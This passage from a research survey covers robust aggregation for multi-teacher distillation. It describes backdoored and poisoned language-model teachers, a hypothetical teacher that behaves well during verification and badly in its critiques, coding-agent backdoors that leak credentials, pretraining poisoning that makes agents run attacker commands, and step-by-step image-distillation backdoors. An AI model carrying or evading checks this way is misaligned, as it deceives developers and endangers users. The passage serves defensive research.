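CA-MKD beat plain averaging in all seven pairings of teacher and student designs, by an average of about 1.1 points. Some of that gain came from also training the student to match the teachers' internal features. In the one pairing tested without feature matching, label-based weighting scored 68.1, compared with 68.9 for plain averaging. The case for using labels to weight teachers is therefore stronger on safety than on accuracy.

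Later methods learn the weights. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation with Reinforcement Learning for Visual Recognition* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to set each teacher's weight, using that teacher's loss on the true labels and its distance from the student. The network's reward is higher when the student predicts the labels well and stays close to that teacher. This should favour teachers that the student already resembles, the opposite of max-divergence selection.

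Checking teachers' predictions against labels exposes a teacher that is wrong on every input. It also exposes a backdoored teacher if the transfer set includes triggered inputs with correct labels. Without triggered inputs, the backdoored teacher's predictions match the labels, so it keeps a full share of the weight. The backdoor can still pass to the student in this case. Wang and Zhao's image backdoors reached students trained only on clean images.

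### Choosing teachers by verified answers

Label-based weights don't carry over directly to on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, so there is no correct next token to compare with each teacher's prediction. He and colleagues check final answers instead, in a method called MT-SDPO:

1. Before training, each teacher answers every question once, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Only teachers that were right may help with that question.
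2. During training, the student writes eight answers to each question, and the program marks them.
3. For each wrong answer, every eligible teacher writes a critique without seeing the correct answer. A filter rejects critiques that reveal the answer or don't quote a concept from the question.
4. A slowly updated copy of the student reads the critiques, along with one of the student's correct answers if there is one, and supplies the probabilities on which the student trains.

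The team compared verified selection with a version that sent each wrong answer to the teacher for its field, without checking whether that teacher could solve the question. Verified selection had a higher average score for four of the five students, by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and tied for the fifth. Compared with the starting models, it raised the average by 4.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 5.6 for OLMo-3 7B but lowered it by 2.6 to 4.0 for the other three students. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy in the weakest field rose from 49.3% to 64.1%, though each field had only 79 test questions.

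Verification helped a lot when the pool contained many mistakes. Without it, all three teachers commented on every wrong answer, even though they had failed the question themselves in about half of the cases. The average for Qwen3 8B was then 6.6 points lower than with verification and 1.9 points lower than the starting model's. These teachers were unreliable but not hostile. Verification would also prevent a hostile teacher from commenting if it was wrong on every question.

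Passing on only text also limits what a hostile teacher can transmit. The teacher's probabilities never reach the student, so it can't use the channel that carried most of the misalignment in Askin and colleagues' experiments. It can still put bad advice in its critiques. MT-SDPO joins the critiques without a vote, and the filter only looks for particular words. On some questions, only one teacher qualifies, and it advises the student alone.

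He and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers one stored answer and doesn't test the critiques the teacher writes later. Because the check covers only the final choice, a teacher could answer every question correctly and still recommend insecure code or flattery in its critiques.

A backdoor could exploit the same gap without a rare trigger. The request for an answer contains only the question and its options, while the request for a critique also contains the student's wrong answer and different instructions. An attacker who knew the method could train the teacher to treat those instructions as the trigger. The teacher would then behave well during verification and badly in every critique. This attack is hypothetical, but its trigger would appear in every request the teacher receives during training, compared with a fraction of a percent in earlier experiments. To catch it, the developer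 would have to grade the critiques, which have no single correct answer for a program to check.

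## Do robust aggregation rules protect the student in practice?

In tests on image classifiers, the best robust rule kept the student close to its normal accuracy with nearly half of the teachers hostile. It did so only against attackers that didn't try to resemble honest teachers, and the honest teachers in those tests had all trained on similar data. Most of the evidence comes from federated distillation, where every participant is a teacher, so researchers can test dozens of them together and make many hostile.

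### Twenty image classifiers, nine of them hostile

Roux and colleagues, who proved the gradient bound for averaged predictions, also ran the most detailed of these tests. Each of their 20 teachers trained on its own labelled images, then predicted class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled images. The server combined these predictions and trained a student on them. This process ran for ten rounds, with the teachers starting each new round from a copy of the latest student. Nine of the teachers were hostile and could coordinate, and they saw the honest teachers' predictions before choosing their own.

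The team tried three attacks, and in each one the hostile teachers put all their probability on a single class:

- **Random class.** For each image, all nine name the same class, picked at random.
- **Least likely class.** They name the class to which the honest teachers give the lowest average probability.
- **Least similar class.** They name the class that least resembles the honest teachers' top choice, according to a separate trained model. A real attacker might not have such a model, and the team included it to see how bad the damage could get.

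The table shows the student's final accuracy on CINIC-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With 20 honest teachers it was 80.2%.

| Rule | Random class | Least likely class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.9% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| Geometric median | 79.3% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Cronus | 76.6% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| ExpGuard | 78.8% | 77.4% | 79.2% |

Even simply averaging the predictions worked well against random labels. When the participants shared model weights instead, two hostile participants out of 20 were enough to ruin the result by sending noise.

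The targeted attacks did far more damage to the mean than random labels did, probably because the student can learn a consistent error. If the hostile teachers always label cats as trucks, the student can learn that rule, whereas random labels follow no pattern, so the student's errors on different images mostly cancel. The targeted attacks probably don't change the top class on more images. By the decision-breakdown formula, a hostile share of 45% changes the top class whenever the honest teachers' margin is below 0.82. A random class should meet that condition about as often as the least likely class, since the honest teachers give it at least as much probability.

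### How the rules work on probabilities

The geometric median can pick the right class when the mean does not. Suppose an image has two plausible classes, and eleven honest teachers give the right one probabilities between 0.55 and 0.95, averaging 0.8, while nine hostile teachers give it zero. The mean is then 0.44, so the wrong class comes out on top. With only two classes, the geometric median is an ordinary median. It falls between the two least confident honest teachers, so it is at least 0.55. With this many attackers, the result depends on those two teachers, and if they had been wrong about the image, the median would have been wrong too.

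Like trimming, taking **coordinate-wise medians** can produce values that don't add up to one. Roux and colleagues give the example of three teachers with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). The medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. The team left such rules out of its tests for this reason. Rescaling would fix this example, giving about 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, but it can't help when each teacher is certain of a different class, because all the medians are then zero.

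**Cronus**, the rule from Chang and colleagues, looks for a group of teachers leaning the same way. Attackers who want to shift the mean without being obvious outliers all have to push in one direction, and this increases the spread of the predictions along it. In the version that Roux and colleagues tested, the server works as follows for each image:

1. Find the direction along which the predictions vary most.
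2. Drop the quarter of the teachers farthest from the mean in that direction.
3. Find the direction again for the remaining teachers, and drop more until half of the original number are left.
4. Average those.

Dropping the teachers farthest from the mean works less well as the hostile share approaches one half, because the mean lies almost midway between the two groups. Suppose the honest teachers average 0 and the hostile teachers are all at 1. With nine hostile teachers out of 20, the mean is 0.45, so each hostile teacher is 0.55 away. An honest teacher at −0.15 is 0.60 away, so the rule drops it first. With one hostile teacher in five, the mean is 0.2 and the hostile teacher is 0.8 away, which makes it much easier to pick out.

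**ExpGuard**, Roux and colleagues' own rule, also uses each teacher's past behaviour. The geometric median and Cronus judge every image separately, so a teacher that was an outlier on the last thousand images starts afresh on the next one. ExpGuard adds up how far each teacher strays over the whole public dataset and updates its weight once per round:

New weight = old weight × exp(−outlier score)

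The server then takes a weighted mean. If a hostile teacher scores 0.5 in every round and an honest one scores 0.1, the honest teacher has about 55 times as much weight after ten rounds. The version in the table measures deviation along the same direction as Cronus, but omits the step of choosing which teachers to drop.

ExpGuard was also the best rule against the targeted attacks on the other datasets. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs, the student scored 68.5% with ExpGuard under the least-similar-class attack and 33.7% with the mean, compared with 69.0% without an attack. ExpGuard did less well on CIFAR-100, where the least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy from 66.8% to 57.2%. The plain mean holds up slightly better than ExpGuard against attacks that stay within the range of the honest teachers' predictions.

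ExpGuard's memory can also reduce accuracy. ExpGuard can take its outlier scores from any robust rule. When Roux and colleagues used distance from the geometric median, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the least-similar-class attack averaged 10.7%, compared with 78.4% for the geometric median without ExpGuard. With scores from Cronus, it was 2.3%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. They nevertheless write that ExpGuard improves every rule. Part of their table looks miscopied, so these figures may be wrong. But such a failure would make sense, because the weights carry over and an early misjudgement keeps counting against the honest teachers.

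If a backdoored teacher's trigger appears in 0.5% of the public inputs and the teacher behaves normally on the rest, its outlier score will be close to an honest teacher's, and ExpGuard will leave the teacher's weight almost unchanged. This is an inference from the formula, since all the attacks in these tests affected every image. The geometric median is computed separately for each input, so it should do better on the triggered ones.

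### Other federated tests

In 2019, Chang and colleagues reported much better results for Cronus than Roux and colleagues later did. With 16 honest and 15 hostile participants on CIFAR-10, the strongest attack in the 2019 tests reduced average accuracy only from 80.1% to 78.0%. On three other datasets, the drop was 1.3 to 1.6 points. Sharing weights and combining them with Krum instead gave 84.5% accuracy without an attack and 18.0% under the strongest one.

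The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Most were designed to corrupt shared weights, and on three of the four datasets the most damaging was simple label flipping. The participants also kept training on their own correctly labelled images, which must have undone some of the harm, but a student that learns only from its teachers has no such labels to train on.

Cronus was also less accurate than weight averaging when every participant was honest. It reached 80.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.4% for weight averaging and 66.8% for participants training alone. Cronus and weight averaging differ in both what the participants share and how the server combines it, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the filter itself reduces accuracy.

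Several studies from 2024 tested attacks on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 50 participants with differing data and a server that took a plain average of their outputs. Hostile participants rearranged their scores so that the second most likely class came first. With 30% of them hostile, average accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fell from 78.7% to 58.2%.

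That average included the attackers' own models. If the honest participants had kept their full accuracy and the attackers' models had been no better than guessing, the average would have been 58.1%. A follow-up, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured the honest participants separately. They scored 68.5% under the same attack and 66.5% with no attack, so the first attack had apparently harmed almost no one but the attackers.

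The follow-up's new attack promotes the same wrong class but replaces the attacker's scores with extreme ones. This time the honest participants suffered:

| Hostile share | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 56.1% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 58.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| 30% | 43.8% | 41.2% | 32.1% |

The SVHN figure is lower with 20% hostile participants than with 30%, so there must be a lot of noise between runs, and the paper gives no error bars. But the contrast between the two attacks fits the theory of averages well. Averaging raw scores is equivalent to the logarithmic pool, in which one participant's influence has no upper limit. Only the attack that sends extreme scores exploits this, since the other just rearranges ordinary scores. If the server converted each participant's scores to probabilities before averaging, participants with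 a 10% share could shift any averaged probability by at most 0.1.

*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) tested a similar attack on three federated systems that classify handwritten digits. The most resistant system converted the averaged scores to probabilities and trained its student on the server. The paper's defence averages each participant's scores for each class, groups participants with similar averages, and treats the largest group as honest. It then gives participants more weight the more closely they resemble that group. With 30% of participants hostile, the defence restored accuracy to near its normal level in all three systems. It would probably miss a backdoor that affects a few inputs in each class, because such a backdoor would barely change the averages.

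### Consensus sampling

A newer method drops the idea of finding the hostile teacher and accepts only outputs that several models could have produced. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which the developer trusts some number s to be safe without knowing which ones. For each prompt:

1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output.
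2. Ask all k models how probable that output was.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest answers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again, up to R rounds in total. If every round fails, give no answer.

An output that only one model finds likely has a high overall average but a low average among the s smallest, so the method usually rejects it. In the five-teacher example, with the hostile teacher certain of C and the developer trusting four teachers, a single round goes like this:

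| Token | Chance of being drawn | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 94% | 0.525 |
| B | 0.16 | 94% | 0.15 |
| C | 0.28 | 36% | 0.10 |

The method outputs C with probability 0.10, the same as under the honest teachers alone, and gives no answer 22.5% of the time. Extra rounds reduce the share of missing answers but make C more likely. With two rounds, the method gives no answer 5% of the time and outputs C with probability 0.12. With unlimited rounds, the probability of C settles at 0.13. The linear pool gives C a probability of 0.28, and the logarithmic pool about 0.71.

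The guarantee covers any set of unsafe outputs, and nobody has to define the set in advance:

Chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In each round, the chance of producing an output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign it. That can't exceed the average over the s safest models, because no s models have a lower average than the s smallest probabilities. Summing this over all unsafe outputs and R rounds proves the bound. If the safe models each produce a certain kind of sabotaged code once in a million responses, ten rounds raise the risk to at most one in 100,000, whatever the hostile models do.

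This approach is better suited to backdoors than the federated defences are, because its guarantee holds separately for every prompt, including triggered ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. The guarantee also covers complete responses, so small shifts can't build up from token to token as they can in the linear pool.

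Kalai and colleagues use the method to choose outputs, not to train a student. A developer could train one on the accepted outputs, or calculate a target at each token by averaging the s smallest probabilities and rescaling. In the five-teacher example, that target is about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13, a sway of 0.03 compared with 0.18 for the linear pool. As long as the four honest teachers agree, a hostile one can raise a token's probability by at most a third. However, the token-by-token calculation loses the guarantee for whole responses, and increases of up to a third at each token could accumulate over a response.

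### Agreement among safe models

Consensus sampling is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this with overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each one. Overlap ranges from 0 for models that never produce the same output to 1 for identical models. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, which is about 35% for ten rounds.

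For long texts, the overlap may be tiny because two honest models can word the same point differently, and each then assigns a very low probability to the other's exact response. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

The safety of a rescaled coordinate-wise median also depends on overlap. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe, the median's risk is at most the safe models' combined risk divided by their overlap. They treat the median as a warm-up because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently over whole responses. For a single token, a developer can easily compute it by going through the whole vocabulary. In the five-teacher example, it returns exactly the honest teachers' probabilities.

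In the main experiment on consensus sampling, two of the three sources were the same unmodified image generator, which made overlap easy. The third was a version that hid a credit card number in its pictures. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It gave no answer on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, and the team describes the experiment as a sanity check.

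*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor that always answers. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. From these it returns the one with the largest total when it adds up only the n − s highest probabilities, where n is the number of models. The risk bound gains a term for this fallback:

Risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

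Z is the chance of acceptance in one round, 0.775 in the five-teacher example. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks quickly as R grows, but how quickly depends on Z. If Z is 0.01, as it might be for long texts, the fallback supplies the answer 90% of the time after ten rounds.

In the five-teacher example, the fallback tends to return C, because most rejected outputs are C, the output the method is meant to reject. With one round, the successor returns whatever it drew, so C has a probability of 0.28, the same as in the linear pool. With two rounds and four trusted teachers, the fallback picks C whenever either rejected output is C, because the hostile teacher's certainty gives C the highest total. C's overall probability is then 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the original method. The paper's experiments set the number of trusted models to only just over half, and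 with that setting the fallback would pick A over C.

Those experiments simulated hostile models by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones. The "safe rate", the share of prompts on which the final answer came from a safe model, was 82.9%, compared with 20.4% for the original method. This measure counts every refusal to answer as a failure, and the original method gave no answer 71.8% of the time. It also counts a harmless answer as a failure if a hostile model wrote it. The figures therefore reflect how often each method answers more than how often the answers are harmful.

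### The specialist who is right

Robust rules risk discarding a lone expert, which can cause a large loss. Suppose the mathematics teacher in a pool of five gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, while the other four each give it 0.05 and agree on the same wrong token. Routing the prompt to the specialist gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and the linear pool gives it 0.22. One round of consensus sampling, with four teachers assumed trustworthy, produces it with probability 0.05. The geometric median equals the other four teachers' distribution, so it also gives the correct token 0.05. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, because the one brilliant model in a group could also be the malicious one.

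A lone safety teacher fares better than a lone expert under consensus sampling, which partly preserves a veto because it always counts low probabilities but may leave out a single high one. If one of the four honest teachers almost rules out C, one round of consensus sampling produces C with probability 0.075, again matching the honest teachers' average, compared with 0.26 in the linear pool and about 0.19 in the logarithmic pool.

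None of the federated tests applied a robust rule to dissimilar teachers, so they provide little evidence of how much such rules would hurt a student taught by specialists. Roux and colleagues tested robust rules on teachers whose data all came from the same distribution, because very different data causes trouble even without an attacker. Yu and colleagues also used similar teachers, splitting one dataset equally. Tang and colleagues used participants with differing data, but their server only averaged. The closest evidence is still Allouah and colleagues' digit experiment, in which robust rules for gradients failed well before half of the workers were hostile.

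A compromise would be to keep each specialist as the main teacher in its own field and use the other teachers only as a check. For example, the developer could limit how far the specialist can raise any token's probability above those the other teachers assign. The limit would have to be loose enough to preserve the specialist's real expertise, so an attacker who corrupted the specialist could still raise the probability of chosen tokens up to that limit.

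### Pools of language models

None of the experiments above trains a student on a combination of one backdoored language-model teacher and several clean ones. That would be the most direct test for a developer using multi-teacher distillation, and its parts already exist. A study could combine one of Fu and colleagues' backdoored teachers with clean models of the same family, include the trigger in 2% of the prompts, and compare the student's ASR under each aggregation rule.

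Suppose the backdoored teacher complies with 85% of triggered requests and each of four honest teachers complies with 3%. If the honest teachers agree on their probabilities, the formulas suggest that the target for compliance at the start of a response is 19% with the linear pool, 3% with the geometric median and about 4% with consensus. A student trained on either of the last two should hardly acquire the backdoor, unless any small remaining difference from the honest teachers grows over the response.

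Differences in wording could make these rules fail, because a rule that compares tokens can't detect that teachers agree on what to do when they phrase it differently. Four honest teachers might all refuse a request but begin with different words ("I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As"), while the backdoored teacher begins with "Sure". If each teacher gives its own first word a probability of 1, the geometric median gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2, no better than the plain mean, and consensus sampling with four trusted teachers never answers. Specialists that started as copies of one model probably share most of their phrasing, which would make these rules work better for them than for teachers from different companies.

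## When do several teachers fail together?

The geometric median and similar rules tolerate a minority of bad teachers, however closely they coordinate, but don't prevent bad teachers from becoming the majority. A bad majority is rare when teachers fail independently, but if one cause can corrupt all of them, a large pool is little safer than a single teacher.

Suppose each of five teachers has a 10% chance of being bad. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are bad is:

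10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9%

If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one teacher. Real pools probably fall in between. The table splits each teacher's 10% risk into a shared part, in which one event makes every teacher bad, and an independent remainder:

| Shared part of the 10% risk | Bad majority among five | Bad majority among nine |
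|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All of it | 10% | 10% |

Adding teachers reduces only the independent part. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that vote on a two-way question. Each model's error depends on a hidden score, and the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model is wrong with probability e, the error of a majority vote can't fall below

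Φ[Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the vote is wrong at least 3.5% of the time, however many models take part.

### A backdoor in the common ancestor

Developers usually make specialists by training copies of one checkpoint, and the student often starts from that checkpoint too. Sun and colleagues started three specialists and the student from one SmolLM3 model, and Nguyen and colleagues did the same with Qwen3.5-9B. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five vision-language specialists, all derived from one Qwen3-VL model. Its student starts as a merge of the specialists' weights, which is possible only because they share an architecture. A shared vocabulary also makes it easy to compare teacher and student token by token.

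If the teachers and the student all start from the same checkpoint and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it, they could all have the backdoor before distillation begins. The outcome then depends on whether later training removes it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on coding agents. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send secret credentials to an attacker. The attack success rate was initially 100%. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and then applied clean reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened beforehand to survive such training.

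| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost nothing. That matters for multi-teacher distillation because specialists often differ only in their reinforcement learning. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, for example, general fine-tuning comes before the specialists branch off, so any backdoor that survives it could reach all of them. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results from teachers with no supervised fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning on its own, but their results suggest that such teachers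 would keep more of an inherited backdoor.

Backdoor survival rates vary widely in other experiments. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 4B model's pretraining text and then trained the model into an agent on clean data. When a file path contained a certain company's name, the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a trigger made of rare characters, the figures were 13.1% and 10.5%. Teachers from different companies could also acquire the same backdoor if the companies trained them on the same poisoned web pages.

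In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model's accuracy on that task was normal. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues trained a second, known backdoor into models that already had one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived at least in part, or their triggers now set off the second backdoor's behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor if the planted behaviour earns reward.

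A weak backdoor in every teacher can be worse than a strong one in a single teacher. Suppose one teacher in five always issues the malicious command on triggered prompts and the other four never do. The linear pool gives the command a probability of 0.2, and the geometric median gives it zero. If all five instead issue it with probability 0.2, both rules give 0.2, because the teachers agree and there are no outliers to remove.

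The reliability weights in Sun and colleagues' TrustMOPD might help here, although a single hostile teacher could easily exploit them. TrustMOPD gives more weight to teachers that have moved far from the common checkpoint. If one specialist's training erased an inherited backdoor, that specialist would differ most from the checkpoint on triggered prompts and would probably get most of the weight. This is an inference from the formula, and it does not hold if all the specialists kept the backdoor.

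### Clean teachers that misread the same input

Teachers with no backdoor can also fail together if an attacker finds inputs that fool them all. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, gave a student a backdoor that its teacher didn't have, by tampering only with the transfer set. On CIFAR-10, the attack had four steps:

1. Add faint noise to pictures of deer until the teacher classifies them as frogs.
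2. Put a small white square in the corner of each picture, as the trigger.
3. Check that the teacher still answers "frog", and rework any picture that fails.
4. Add the finished pictures to the transfer set.

The white square did not affect the teacher's predictions on ordinary pictures. But in the student's transfer set, the square appeared only on pictures that the teacher classified as frogs, so the student learned to associate the two. A student trained only to match the teacher's probabilities classified normal deer pictures as frogs 99% of the time when the square was added without noise. The rate was 3% when the transfer set did not include the manipulated pictures.

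In a separate test, the team varied the poisoning rate, defined as the share of deer pictures they replaced. The ASR was about 75% at a rate of 10% and above 95% at 100%. Deer are one of ten equally common classes, so the 10% rate is about 500 pictures, or 1% of the transfer set. The student's accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 75% at every rate, so a developer could not have detected the attack from it.

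A clean teacher did protect the student against a simpler attack, in which the pictures had the white square and a false "frog" label but no noise. That attack worked when the student learned from the labels, but the ASR fell to nearly zero when the student learned only from the teacher, which still recognised the deer. This protection fails against the manipulated pictures because the teacher itself gives the wrong answer.

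The noise had to produce a confident, stable mistake. When it was computed with one well-known method, the student's attack success rate was only 6%. The study also covers only one pair of classes per dataset, and the attacker could check every picture against the teacher before using it.

Ma, Mitra and colleagues used one teacher. Adding more would help only if the teachers didn't misclassify the same pictures. Suppose five teachers classify a picture of a deer, and each gives a probability of 1 to either "deer" or "frog". If the noise makes one teacher choose "frog", the linear pool gives "frog" a probability of 0.2 and the geometric median gives it 0. If the noise makes three choose "frog", the linear pool gives it 0.6 and the geometric median gives it 1, which discards the two correct answers. None of these teachers has been tampered with, so a developer who checked all five for tampering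 would have found nothing.

Different models sometimes share such weaknesses, as Wang and Zhao showed by fooling clean image classifiers with a single faint pattern. Specialists copied from one checkpoint probably share more weaknesses than unrelated models. An attacker who could query the whole pool could also extend step 3 by keeping only the pictures that fool a majority of the teachers.

A similar attack on language models might combine a trigger with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. If the jailbreak worked on most of the teachers, those teachers would favour complying, and the student might learn to comply whenever it saw the trigger. This is speculation, since the experiments covered only images.

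### Ordinary mistakes that models share

Even with no attacker, language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was wrong on 28% of 1,000 questions, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these questions may be ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

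A standard formula converts the average correlation between models' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

Effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent voting would give.

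Newer and more accurate models do not make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Ten judges built from weaker open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors on numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65 independent ones.

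When models are wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, which affects a majority vote more than how often they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement between wrong answers on a test of Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

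Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole pool fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No rule that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would inflate it.

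Shared mistakes also help an attacker. An attacker who controls one of five teachers can complete a majority for a wrong answer whenever two honest teachers give that answer. If the four honest teachers each err independently on 10% of questions, at least two are wrong on about 5% of them, often with different answers. Correlated errors make it more likely that two are wrong at once and that their wrong answers match.

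### How much a more varied pool helps

Choosing teachers from different families seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

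If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both accept the same false claim only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. They used probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. The measured rate of joint acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the joint rate was slightly higher across families.

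Choosing models for how much they differ works somewhat better than choosing them by family name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write and picked the groups of five that differed most. Majority votes by these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the group of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

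None of these studies measured specialists copied from one checkpoint. The closest evidence comes from two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Specialists trained for different fields might have less correlated errors than these two judges.

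*Hidden Clones* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give each model family a single vote. In a pool of four sibling specialists and one outside model, that leaves two votes, too few for any majority rule to protect the student. Adding unrelated teachers would provide more votes but introduce problems that shared ancestry avoids, including mismatched vocabularies, different phrasing and less stable training.

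## What can weaken a bad teacher's signal besides aggregation?

A developer can also act on each teacher's signal separately, by capping its size or by comparing the teacher with itself. Neither method requires identifying an honest majority. Self-comparison can work even when only one specialist scores each prompt or when every teacher has the same backdoor. Most published tests use a single teacher, so the figures below for pools of teachers are calculations rather than test results.

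### Capping each teacher's log-ratio

One hostile teacher can dominate the logarithmic pool because log-probabilities have no lower limit. A cap on each teacher's contribution restores one. In the simplest version of OPD with several teachers, the reward for writing token v is a weighted average of the log-ratios between each teacher's probability pᵢ(v) and the student's q(v). Suppose the developer limits each log-ratio to the range from −c to c before averaging:

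Reward(v) = Σ wᵢ × clip(ln[pᵢ(v) / q(v)], −c, c)

Training stops moving the student when every token earns the same reward. A hostile teacher with weight w can raise one token's reward by at most wc and lower another's by the same amount, a difference of 2wc. As the student shifts, the honest teachers push back. They cancel the difference once the odds between the two tokens have changed by a factor of

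e^(2wc / (1 − w))

The hostile teacher can't exceed this factor, however extreme its probabilities, as long as the honest teachers' own log-ratios stay within the cap. In the five-teacher example, a cap of 1 limits the factor to 1.65. The table shows where the student ends up if the hostile teacher gives A and B one in a million each:

| Cap | Largest ratio that counts in full | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
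| 1 | 2.7 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| None | No limit | 0.21 | 0.71 |

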